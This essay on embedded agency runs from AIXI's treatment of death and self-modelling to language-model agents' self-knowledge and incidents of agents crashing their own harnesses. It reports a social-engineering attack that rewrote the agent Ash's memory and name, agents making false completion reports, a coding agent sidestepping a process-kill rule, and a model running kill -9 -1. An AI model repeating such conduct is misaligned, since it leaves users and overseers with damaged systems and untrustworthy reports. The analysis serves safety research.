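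Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually acquired one. An agent can learn part of such a concept from minor damage or from seeing others damaged, but it has nothing to learn from if its first serious accident is fatal.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent one kind of ending, because a program can stop producing output. When some of the programs under consideration may stop, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete set of probabilities a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die:

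probability of death = 1 − Σ *ν*(*e* | history, action)

Here *ν* is the agent's model of the environment, and the sum covers every percept that could come next. If the model gives a red light a probability of 0.6 and a green light 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of death. The agent's policy needs a new percept to select another action, so the agent stops acting when the percepts end.

Martin and colleagues also considered a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives it the same percept. They proved that a reward-maximizing agent behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in that state is always 0. An agent can therefore take its death into account without explicitly representing it.

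The fixed value of 0 has a strange consequence. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at every step for as long as it survives, and each future reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. Survival is then worth:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5

An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step while alive and none after death values survival at 5 and death at 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward it receives lowers the reward for survival to −0.5 per step and its value to −5. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

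In ordinary reinforcement learning, this subtraction would make no difference, because the reward in the death state would fall as well:

| | Survival | Death as missing probability | Death as an ordinary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

Survival is better by 5 in both rows when death is an ordinary state, but the shift reverses the agent's preference when death is represented as missing probability. Martin and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that already knows its true environment will choose certain, immediate death if some action leads to it and all the agent's rewards are negative.

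They suggested that this could serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledged that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design.

This treatment answers part of the anvil problem, because it lets an agent assign a probability to the end of its percepts and weigh that against other outcomes. But the missing probability covers only a complete stop. If a blow to the computer altered the agent's code so that it kept receiving percepts but chose badly, no probability would be missing. Bensinger also argued that a program that stops is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a prediction of a world without AIXI. The distinction matters if the agent's designers care about what happens after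 it is gone, which AIXI's formula leaves out because it counts only the rewards that AIXI receives.

### How survival makes an agent feel safe

An agent that doesn't know its true environment has to estimate how likely it is to die. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely. They produce the same percepts in the same proportions, but one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step and the other never does. Each time the agent survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. If the environment really is risky, the agent's estimates change as follows:

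| Steps survived | Probability that the environment is risky | Estimated chance of dying at the next step | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

The agent's death is the only evidence that could favor the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from it. Martin and colleagues proved that while the agent lives, the odds it assigns to the risky environment over its safe counterpart never rise. AIXI's estimate of its chance of death at each step it actually takes falls toward zero, whatever the true chance is. In the risky environment above, an agent would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5 percent, of surviving 50 steps, but any agent that did would be nearly certain that it was safe.

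This false confidence is limited to risks that the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, its experience is the same whether the fall would be fatal or harmless, so its estimate of the risk of jumping need not decrease. A long record of safe operation is therefore poor evidence about actions the agent has never tried. The record is better evidence about actions it has often tried, but such records come only from agents that survived.

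### Computing the agent inside the environment

A more radical solution is to let the environment run the agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, did this in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. At this stage, a separate computer with unlimited power still works out what the code does.

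In the second stage, they removed the separate computer, so the environment also carries out the agent's calculations. If *π*ₜ is the agent's code and memory at step *t*, its value is:

*V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) = Σ *ρ*(*π*ₜ | *π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) [*γ*ₜ *u*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ) + *V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ)]

The function *ρ* gives the probability that the environment turns the agent into *π*ₜ, *u* scores the result, and *γ*ₜ is the importance of that step. The sum covers every possible *π*ₜ.

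Unlike AIXI's formula, which has a maximum at every step, this one has no maximum. The only maximization happens before the start, when somebody chooses the best initial program, *π*₁, up to a certain length. From then on, the agent does whatever the environment computes. An anvil that smashes the agent's computer is one way *π*ₜ₋₁ can become *π*ₜ, so the theory covers both sudden death and damage that changes the agent's choices.

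Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". The score is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterward. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect and avoid them.

The square marks the agent's boundary only at the start. The heart may drift out of its original cells, and Orseau and Ring write that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear" once the agent interacts with its surroundings. After that, *π*ₜ is just the part of the environment that the score depends on, and it can include the whole grid. Orseau and Ring list where the boundary lies as a question their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they do not answer it.

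The theory is also hard to use. Whoever chooses the initial program needs to know *ρ*, which for a real agent means the laws and state of the universe. No learner can be universally best if the environment can interfere with the code, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the theory seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

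*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the same contrast with two imaginary agents. Alexei acts on his world from outside, as AIXI does. Emmy is an embedded agent, made of the same pieces as everything around her. She can therefore reason about herself as she would about any other object, but parts of her can also threaten her goals. While solving a problem, she might create a subroutine that pursues its own goal and becomes too powerful for her to control. A boundary drawn around all of Emmy's parts would include this subroutine, so it would not separate what serves her goals from what threatens them.

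### Agents that predict their own actions

Some researchers have kept more of AIXI's structure and tried to include the agent in its own hypotheses. A learner's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if its hypotheses include the true world, a condition called the grain of truth. AIXI does not meet this condition in a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any program it considers.

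Adding the missing world is difficult because the two agents' hypotheses depend on each other. If agent A adds B's decision rule to its hypotheses, A's best decisions may change. B then has to add A's new rule, which may change B's decisions. The solution has to be a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found such a set using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that a program can query to find out whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some number, even if that other program uses the same oracle. A program could try to create a paradox by querying whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random, which makes the probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

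Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include worlds with other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but add that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions. It uses one set of hypotheses for its own decision rule and a separate set for the environment, so it learns nothing about the environment from what it learns about itself.

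Wyeth and Hutter studied a version called joint AIXI, which uses one set of hypotheses for both actions and percepts. They proved that in an environment that repeats each action back as the next percept, there are some sequences of actions for which the model never reliably learns this rule. An adversary would have to choose those actions, and nobody has established whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. A standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for any environment that involves no chance.

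The most complete theory so far comes from Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent therefore learns from its own actions as well as from what it sees. If *w*(*λ*) is the probability of universe *λ*, and *ρ*(*a*) is the average probability that all the universes together give to action *a*, then taking that action changes the probability to:

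*w*(*λ* | *a*) = *w*(*λ*) × *λ*(*a*) ÷ *ρ*(*a*)

Suppose an agent shares its world with a copy of itself and considers two universes equally likely. In one, each of the two cooperates with probability 0.9; in the other, each does so with probability 0.2. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If the agent cooperates, the probability that the copy also cooperates is 0.77, compared with 0.28 if the agent refuses. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, but it is evidence about it, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents use such evidence when they plan. This way of making decisions is contested. Under causal decision theory, the main alternative, an agent considers only what its actions cause.

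Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, both with reflective oracles and with a new construction, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can query. In theory, the agents can therefore predict one another accurately, even while each is predicting the others. This result also removes the strict separation between what an agent knows about itself and what it knows about the world.

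The anvil problem remains unsolved. Meulemans and colleagues' list of what a theory of embedded agents should achieve leaves out cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. When their ideal agent plans, it replaces its predictions of its own actions with the best possible policy, so it still assumes that it will choose well after any accident.

A simpler version of their agent may come closer to solving this. It plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. Its hypotheses could include a universe in which a damaged computer produces useless actions, and the agent could then count those actions against dropping the anvil. AIXI cannot do this, because it assumes it will make the best choice at every step it plans for. The simpler agent would still need some reason to give that hypothesis enough weight before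 the anvil fell.

Gathering such evidence can be dangerous. An agent that starts with a firm belief that any change in its behavior would be disastrous may never make one, and so never discover that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues point out that self-prediction can make this worse, because the agent may treat a change in its own behavior as evidence that it is in a bad universe.

Forcing the agent to try things at random can correct the belief, but it can also disable the agent. This can happen even when an exploring agent is mathematically guaranteed to eventually behave optimally, because once the agent can no longer affect the world, every policy is equally good and anything it does counts as optimal.

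## What language-model agents know about the systems that run them

A language-model agent can learn about the machine it runs on without putting that machine at risk. Its model was trained on text about computers and AI systems, its harness supplies some facts when a session starts, and the agent can run commands that report on the machine. The agent may learn from these sources which model it is, what it can do, which programs and hardware run it, and which messages, files and processes it produced.

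An agent can know some facts about the system that runs it without knowing others. For example, a model may correctly give its own name but have no information about the 2-gigabyte memory limit that is about to stop its harness. Here, an agent knows a fact if it can report or act on it, whether or not it has anything like human understanding.

### What training teaches a model about itself

Developers collect most of a model's training text before the model exists, so the text describes earlier systems, and the model can apply those descriptions to itself. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training text included many of ChatGPT's answers.

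Developers correct such errors by training the model on conversations in which it gives the right name and maker. They may also teach it what it can and cannot do, but this knowledge goes out of date when its tools change. For example, a model trained to say that it cannot browse the web may refuse tasks that require browsing, even after a user runs it in a harness with a browser.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure what models know about themselves. Its more than 13,000 questions fall into seven categories and include tasks such as recognizing text that the model wrote, predicting its own behavior, and telling a test from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Chat assistants outscored the base models they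 were built from but did no better on general knowledge, which suggests that assistant training added self-knowledge in particular.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe a learned behavior that nobody has described to it. They trained models on examples of one behavior, such as choosing the risky option in economic decisions or writing insecure code. The examples never named the behavior, yet the trained models described themselves as risk-seeking or reported that their code was insecure. Some models could also tell whether training had given them a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a certain trigger, but by default they could not state the trigger.

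In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models know their current internal state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added it during an unrelated task, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

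In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept earlier, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Models can therefore have some basis for telling their own output from inserted text, but a researcher can mislead them.

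In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether models can predict their own success at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities of success to the tasks they went on to complete than to those they failed. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

A model can correctly rank tasks by difficulty and still misjudge when to ask for help. Suppose it estimates a 95 percent chance of success on easy tasks and 85 percent on hard ones, but succeeds at only 80 percent of the easy tasks and 40 percent of the hard ones. If it is told to consult a person whenever its estimate is below 70 percent, it will never do so, even though it fails 60 percent of the hard tasks.

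None of these four tests checks whether an agent knows which process runs it, how much disk space it has left, or what would happen if a given program stopped. These facts differ from one computer to the next, so the agent cannot learn them in training and has to get them from its harness or the machine. Similarly, general training did not let vision-language models reliably pick out a particular robot's body.

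### What OpenClaw's files tell the model

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, a shell, a file system and a scheduler. Much of what it sends the model comes from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how these files worked in February 2026. A turn is one round in which the harness calls the model and carries out its response.

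| File | Contents | When the model received it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Personality and limits | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name | Every turn |
| USER.md | Facts about the user | Every turn |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | In private sessions only |
| Daily logs | Running notes | When the agent opened them |

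Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the text of a file such as SOUL.md is already in the prompt when the model starts work, so the model does not choose whether to read it. The agent has to read the daily logs itself, following an instruction in the default AGENTS.md, and if it skips this step, it starts without yesterday's notes.

The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md tells the agent that it starts each session fresh and that the files are its memory. It also invites the agent to update SOUL.md as it learns who it is, and to tell the user about any change.

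This arrangement preserves an agent's mistakes along with what it learns. If an agent wrongly notes that its mail program is broken, the harness will return that note in later sessions as part of the agent's own memory, and nothing in the file will show whether the agent checked it or guessed.

Other people can also change what an agent believes about itself. In the February study, a researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash persuaded it to overwrite its files and take a new name. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) shows two versions of MEMORY.md that Ash wrote ten minutes apart during the attack. The later one still named the agent "Amber", and Ash got its old name back only in a separate session. Three agents in the study made 707 edits to text files like this in 22 days, including 71 to MEMORY.md, so people would have struggled to check each change.

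Even an accurate file may not reach the model in full. According to the *System prompt* page of OpenClaw's current documentation, the harness by default cuts each file at 20,000 characters and all the files together at 60,000. If MEMORY.md has 30,000 characters, a third of it is missing from the prompt. The model receives a notice that some files are incomplete and should be read directly, but the notice does not name them. On one type of harness, the agent looks up MEMORY.md with a search tool instead. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, receive only AGENTS.md, so they may lack facts that the main agent has.

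An agent can also be wrong about when the harness loads its instruction files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* now describes the harness as inserting the files on the first turn of a new session, while the February study describes it as inserting them on every turn. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to another harness called Hermes, warns that edits to SOUL.md or AGENTS.md take effect only after the session restarts. Under such a rule, an agent that edits its instructions mid-session may keep working from the old ones, although the file on disk contains the new ones.

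An agent can also edit the wrong copy of its workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that old installations may leave extra workspace folders behind, and that only one is active at a time. An agent's notes about its tools can be wrong too, because writing that a tool exists does not install it.

The harness changes too. TOOLS.md is no longer in the list of inserted files, and notes on tools now go in a section of AGENTS.md. A model that learned about OpenClaw from text written in February could therefore look for a file that the harness no longer uses. OpenClaw's current prompt instructs the model to trust the documentation over its memory notes on how OpenClaw works, and to inspect the source code if the documentation is out of date.

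The prompt also includes a line identifying the host computer, operating system, model and session. A separate message lists the commands and sub-agents that are running. According to OpenClaw, an empty list does not prove that nothing else is running, because the list covers only certain kinds of work at one moment. An agent that started a background program last week could receive an empty list while that program is still running.

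### Inspecting the machine

Commands give an agent more recent information than its files. To find its harness, an agent can follow the process tree upward from its shell. Other standard Linux commands report on storage, memory and permissions, but each answer has limits:

| What the agent wants to know | Common command | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which process started another | `ps` | A container can hide processes outside it, and a program gets a new parent if its old one ends |
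| How much disk space is free | `df` | The user may have a lower limit, or another program may fill the space |
| How much memory is free | `free` | In a container, the figure often describes the whole host |
| Which user the agent runs as | `id` | A sandbox may block actions that this user could normally take |

Suppose an agent runs in a container with a 2-gigabyte memory limit on a computer that has 64 gigabytes. The command `free` reports 40 gigabytes available, so the agent starts a job that needs 8. When the job exceeds the container's limit, the kernel kills a process in the container to recover memory. That process may be the job or the harness. The agent read the output correctly, but `free` reports memory for the whole computer, and Linux keeps the container's limit in a separate file.

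A correct answer can also become outdated. An agent might save its test server's process ID (PID) in MEMORY.md and read it the next day, after the computer has restarted. Another program may now have that PID, and the agent would end that program if it relied on the note. The agent should look up the process again just before acting.

These commands reveal little about the model if it runs on a company's server. The settings may contain the name of the model the harness requests, but the agent has to trust the company to answer with that model.

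### The Agents of Chaos study

Shapira and colleagues studied agents that had access to nearly all of these sources. They ran OpenClaw agents on virtual machines, each with 20 gigabytes of storage, and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could change any file in their workspaces. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail through ordinary conversation, false identities and hidden instructions. The study describes eleven cases in detail, along with five in which the agents resisted an attack or did not fail as the researchers had expected.

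This design can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. People started most of the agents' actions, and the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Some details changed between versions of the paper. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that one conversation between two agents lasted at least nine days, while the later version reports that it lasted about an hour.

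Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents' lack of a self-model. They say the agents took irreversible actions without recognizing that they had exceeded their competence. They use the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which has levels from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while one at level 3 can also recognize when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a person. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents took actions suited to level 4 with a level 2 understanding.

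They list two other missing parts: a model of whom the agent serves and whom its actions affect, and a reliable place to work things out in private. Ash, for example, misjudged who could see its output when it announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only".

### How Flux mistook itself for a twin

The Flux case began with two agents that a user was prompting every few messages. Their owner mistakenly thought they were answering each other without end, panicked, and shut down Flux. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

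In the third of four attempts, a researcher asked the agent Ash to contact another agent, Flux, on Discord and discuss their recent projects. After both agents joined the conversation, Flux saw its own messages in the channel under its user ID and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It described itself and the copy as "the same agent in two session contexts or forked from identical workspace state". It then began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the copy.

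Ash correctly wrote that Flux was reading its own messages as replies from "the other Flux", but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion by itself and ended the conversation.

The idea of a twin was somewhat plausible, because OpenClaw can run scheduled tasks in a session separate from the agent's main conversation, and both sessions can use the same name and workspace. A harness normally marks a model's earlier replies as its own, but when Flux read its own reply back from Discord, it probably arrived in the same form as everyone else's messages.

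Flux chose to test whether it had a twin running from the same workspace by checking whether their source code matched. The code would also match if Flux was alone, because Flux would be comparing it with itself, so the result could not change the odds. Bongard's four-legged robot avoided such uninformative tests when it chose between rival models of its body.

A better test was to compare the twin's messages with a record of what Flux had sent. If a complete record lacked even one message sent under Flux's name, that would be strong evidence of another sender. If it contained them all, Flux would have no reason to suppose that a twin existed. OpenClaw keeps transcripts of sessions, so Flux could probably have checked.

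Pausing would have worked less well for Flux than it did for the TIAGo robot, because a real twin that only answered messages would also have stopped writing when Flux did.

Ash and Flux ran on the same model, but Ash gave the right explanation and Flux gave the wrong one. Flux therefore did not lack general knowledge about chat channels. The difference must have come from the two agents' prompts and histories, or from chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

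### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Ash's email trouble is a clearer example of knowledge that was available but not used. Ash told a researcher that its mail connection had failed and that it could not fix the problem itself, so it suggested waiting for its owner. The researcher kept pressing and eventually asked what was stopping it. Ash then found a working mail tool on its own machine that had been made for it to use. It read and answered the researcher's message 33 minutes after suggesting the wait.

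Ash offered to hand the problem to its owner, so this case does not fit the description of an agent that cannot tell when to hand over a task. Ash had a view of its own abilities, but it underestimated them. A search of its own tools would have corrected the error.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to remove people's names from its memory. Ash deleted them from its files and announced that the record was gone, although the conversation in its current session still contained them. When a second researcher noticed, Ash accurately explained the difference between its files and the session, which it had not applied when it said the record was gone.

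Other cases support the same conclusion. Ash called resetting its mail client a "nuclear" option, then reset it. It also correctly listed the problems with background scripts that never end, but left two running. Mira promised to refuse certain requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of this in its memory files. Shapira and colleagues cite an overloaded mail server as evidence that agents have no concept of their resource limits, but their index of chat logs includes one in which Doug identified email attachments as a way to overload the server.

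Mira at first lacked an accurate picture of its own machine. Doug tried to teach it how to download research papers, assuming their machines were alike, but Mira checked and found that it had no browser. It then tried a direct download, noticed that the file was only 1.9 kilobytes, and discovered that, instead of the paper, the website had sent a test to check that the visitor was human. Doug suggested a different address, which worked. Mira built its picture of the machine by inspection, which an agent wholly unable to model itself could not have done.

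Ash also lacked the ability to keep its promises to stop talking. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever somebody new wrote to it. The harness called the model for each message, and Ash had no way to block them. Knowing this could have kept Ash from making the promises, though it would not have given Ash a way to stay silent. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a reserved reply that lets agents on external messaging channels end a turn without posting anything.

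The agents had partial and sometimes wrong models of themselves and often failed to consult them before acting, so saying they had "no self-model" is too broad. The evidence is limited, because most of these examples involve one agent, Ash. An agent's correct answer after a mistake also doesn't prove that it would have given the same answer beforehand, since the question may have alerted it to the problem.

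An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some agents to predict the result of an action and giving others the chance to take it, but Shapira and colleagues did not run this comparison. Suppose the first group predicts the harm in 90 of 100 trials, but the second group avoids it in only 40. If the groups are alike, missing knowledge could account for about 10 of the 60 harmful actions. The other 50 would need another explanation, such as a failure to make the prediction before acting.

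## Recorded cases of agents damaging what they run on

When a coding agent fails to predict the effect of a command, the command can stop the agent. Users, researchers and companies have described several such accidents since 2024. An accident counts as self-damage if the agent harmed something it needed to run, such as its harness, memory, tools or the computer that ran them.

This test excludes much of the harm that agents do. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, but the agent did not need that database to run. An agent that deletes a user's photographs from the laptop it runs on has harmed the user but can keep working. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing where the harness ran and what stopped working, as well as which command the agent issued.

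### How a coding agent ends its own host

GitHub Copilot CLI is a command-line coding agent. A 2026 bug report describes a case in which the agent needed to stop part of an application on a Windows computer to rebuild it. The agent wrote a command that forcibly ended every process named "node" or "dotnet" that had started in the last three hours. According to the report, these included the process that ran Copilot CLI.

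An invented set of processes shows how this happens:

| PID | Program name | Role | Parent | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | node | Server from another project | Not in this tree | Yesterday |
| 400 | node | Harness | The user's terminal | 9:00 |
| 412 | bash | Shell | 400 | 9:01 |
| 431 | node | Test server | 412 | 9:20 |

At 10:00, the user asks the agent to stop the test server, process 431. A command to end process 431 stops only the server. A command to end every node process also ends process 388, an older, unrelated program, and process 400, the harness the agent runs on. If the agent limits the command to processes started in the last three hours, it leaves 388 running but still ends the harness, which started an hour ago. The limit fails to protect the harness in any session shorter than three hours.

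The operating system allows the command because the harness and the shell run as the same user. Ending a parent process does not automatically end its children, so the shell can continue through the list after the harness has exited. The test server stops, as the user wanted, but the harness is no longer running to pass the result to the model. If someone restarts the harness and resumes the conversation, the saved record may end with a tool call that has no result.

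Copilot's agent learned almost as little about what had happened. Its next two tool calls returned only a message that this tool or a previous one had been interrupted. An ordinary fault could produce the same message, and the agent assumed that was the cause. It worked out what had happened only after the user asked whether it was still there. It had made the same mistake on an earlier turn and seen the same message.

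Copilot's instructions told the agent to end processes by a specific PID and prohibited commands that kill by name. The agent's command passed the system a PID for each process but selected those PIDs by name, so it followed part of the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The rule did not mention that the agent's own host had the same name as many ordinary programs. Including that fact might have helped the agent see that killing by name and killing by PIDs selected by name were both dangerous.

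The report gives the exact command, software version and message, but is less clear about which process died. It names the node process "and/or" a dotnet process beneath it, in first-person wording that suggests the agent itself wrote the diagnosis afterward. A later tool call still returned a message, so some part of Copilot CLI must have survived or restarted. The agent may have destroyed only the part that ran its shell.

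A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, reported a similar accident in which a command to end every process named "node" crashed the whole editor, including the agent. The user gave no log, version number or original request, so the report adds little beyond evidence that a second product has the same weakness.

### A command that spares almost nothing

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working in a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together on one machine. Many of the model's `find` processes, which search for files, were stuck, and every shell command hung. The model then ran `kill -9 -1`, which targets every process the model has permission to kill, including those that aren't stuck.

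In the command `kill -9 -1`, the 9 is a signal that programs cannot catch or ignore, and the -1, given in place of a PID, selects every process that the caller has permission to signal. The command timed out and did not execute, so this was a near miss.

If it had executed, Linux would have spared process 1 and the process that sent the signal, as *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* explains. Process 1 is the first process that a system starts, and a container normally has its own. Suppose the harness, shell and test server from the earlier example all run in one container as the same ordinary user:

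| Process | Would the command end it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 in the container | No | Linux exempts it |
| Harness (400) | Yes | It runs as the same user |
| Shell (412) | Depends | Linux spares it if it sends the signal itself, but not if it starts a separate program to do so |
| Test server (431) | Yes | It runs as the same user |
| Another user's process in the container | No | The agent lacks permission |
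| Any process outside the container | No | The container hides it |

These answers depend on the setup. Some containers start the harness as process 1, which would happen to protect it from this command. An agent with administrator rights could usually also end other users' processes in the container.

The command might not have ended the processes that caused the trouble. A `find` process can hang because it is waiting for a disk or network drive that does not respond, and Linux often cannot end such a process until the wait is over. In that case, the command would have ended only the healthy processes.

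The model had little chance to investigate, because listing the running processes also requires a shell command. However, any Linux manual explains what −1 means, so the model could have predicted that the command would affect far more than the stuck searches, even if it could not have named every process at risk.

OpenAI could examine its own model's activity, so it is a good source for what the model ran. But its account of the incident is a few sentences long and does not specify whether the harness was in the pod. If the harness ran elsewhere, the command would have ended the model's jobs and perhaps its shell, but not the harness. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity. *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* treats it as a useful warning because the command could kill every process the model had permission to kill, not just the stuck ones.

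### When the harness loses track of its own processes

An agent can crash its own harness even when it chooses the right process to end. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* summarizes a bug report about Docker, a program for running containers. When a user or the agent ended a background process inside a Docker container, Claude Code itself crashed with exit code 137, which normally means that signal 9 stopped the program (128 + 9).

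SynapseAI attributes the crash to faulty permissions, network settings or environment variables. This is too general to explain why ending one process would stop another. A more likely cause is that the two processes shared a session or process group, since the suggested workaround starts the background server with `setsid`, a command that puts a program in a new session and process group.

Linux can send one signal to every process in a group, and programs that a script starts usually share a group unless something separates them. If the harness (400), shell (412) and test server (431) were in the same group, a signal sent to the server's group would end all three. The workaround would prevent this, but Claude Code could then no longer monitor the server or report when it finishes.

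The exit code cannot confirm this explanation, because the kernel sends the same signal when a container runs out of memory. A server that used too much memory could have caused the same crash. Either way, the harness had stopped, so the agent could see nothing until somebody restarted the harness.

*Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes how the Claude Code harness received a false list of its own processes. The harness ran a standard program called `pgrep` to keep track of its child processes, but the author's Mac had a faulty version that returned every process on the computer. In the invented example, a working `pgrep` would return only process 412, while the faulty one would return all four processes and everything else on the machine.

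The author suspects Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again for each process the first query returned. On a computer with 300 processes, the first query would lead to 300 more, and those could lead to 90,000. Another program, PM2, had the same fault, which started hundreds of `pgrep` processes and typically made the computer unusable. The author removed the faulty version and thought this had solved the problem.

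The explanation is one user's inference, although the similar fault in PM2 supports it. If it is right, the harness used a list of its own parts that included the whole computer, and the language model did not contribute to the accident. The agent's commands could all have been sensible.

### Runaway processes and full storage

An agent can also exhaust a resource it shares with its harness. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI described this problem in the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, code them and report the results. In one run, the system changed its experiment code so that the code relaunched itself, and Python processes multiplied out of control until a person intervened.

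In another run, the AI Scientist saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model it was training, after every update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The experiments ran on the same machine as the program that controlled the AI Scientist, so a shortage of memory or disk space could have stopped both.

Sakana AI's researchers reported these incidents themselves, so the incidents probably happened, but the reports are brief. The relaunch is not good evidence that the system was trying to preserve itself. Restarting a script is an ordinary programming step, and a script that restarts itself without a stopping condition will keep starting new processes regardless of what its author intended.

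Ash, an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, created a milder version of this problem. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file, so each check would change the file. Ash started two scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete.

The scripts ran on the same virtual machine as Ash's harness. Two small scripts are unlikely to overload a machine, and the study does not report that they did, but each similar request could add more scripts. Ash could have listed the scripts and ended them at any time. In a later test, Ash and Flux exchanged messages for about an hour before stopping the scheduled jobs that relayed the messages. Flux had also set up a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

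Memory files can grow in the same way. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with the researcher, and each agent created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working normally. The agents had not told their owner that their storage use was growing.

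Ten such attachments total about 100 megabytes, or 0.5 percent of the 20 gigabytes of disk space on each agent's virtual machine, so the mail server probably reached some limit smaller than the disk. An agent could have checked its disk, found plenty of free space, and still overloaded the server. The researcher supplied most of the load, so this is a weaker case of an agent damaging itself than the runaway scripts.

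Codex's harness may have caused slower damage. Notebookcheck reported in June 2026 that Codex was adding and deleting log entries tens of thousands of times a minute. Solid-state drives tolerate a limited amount of writing, so this could shorten the life of the drive Codex runs on. The harness kept deleting old entries, so a user who checked the log file's size would have underestimated the wear. About 71 percent of the logged data was detailed debugging messages with little value for most users. The harness wrote them without any decision by the model.

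### A reset that left the email in place

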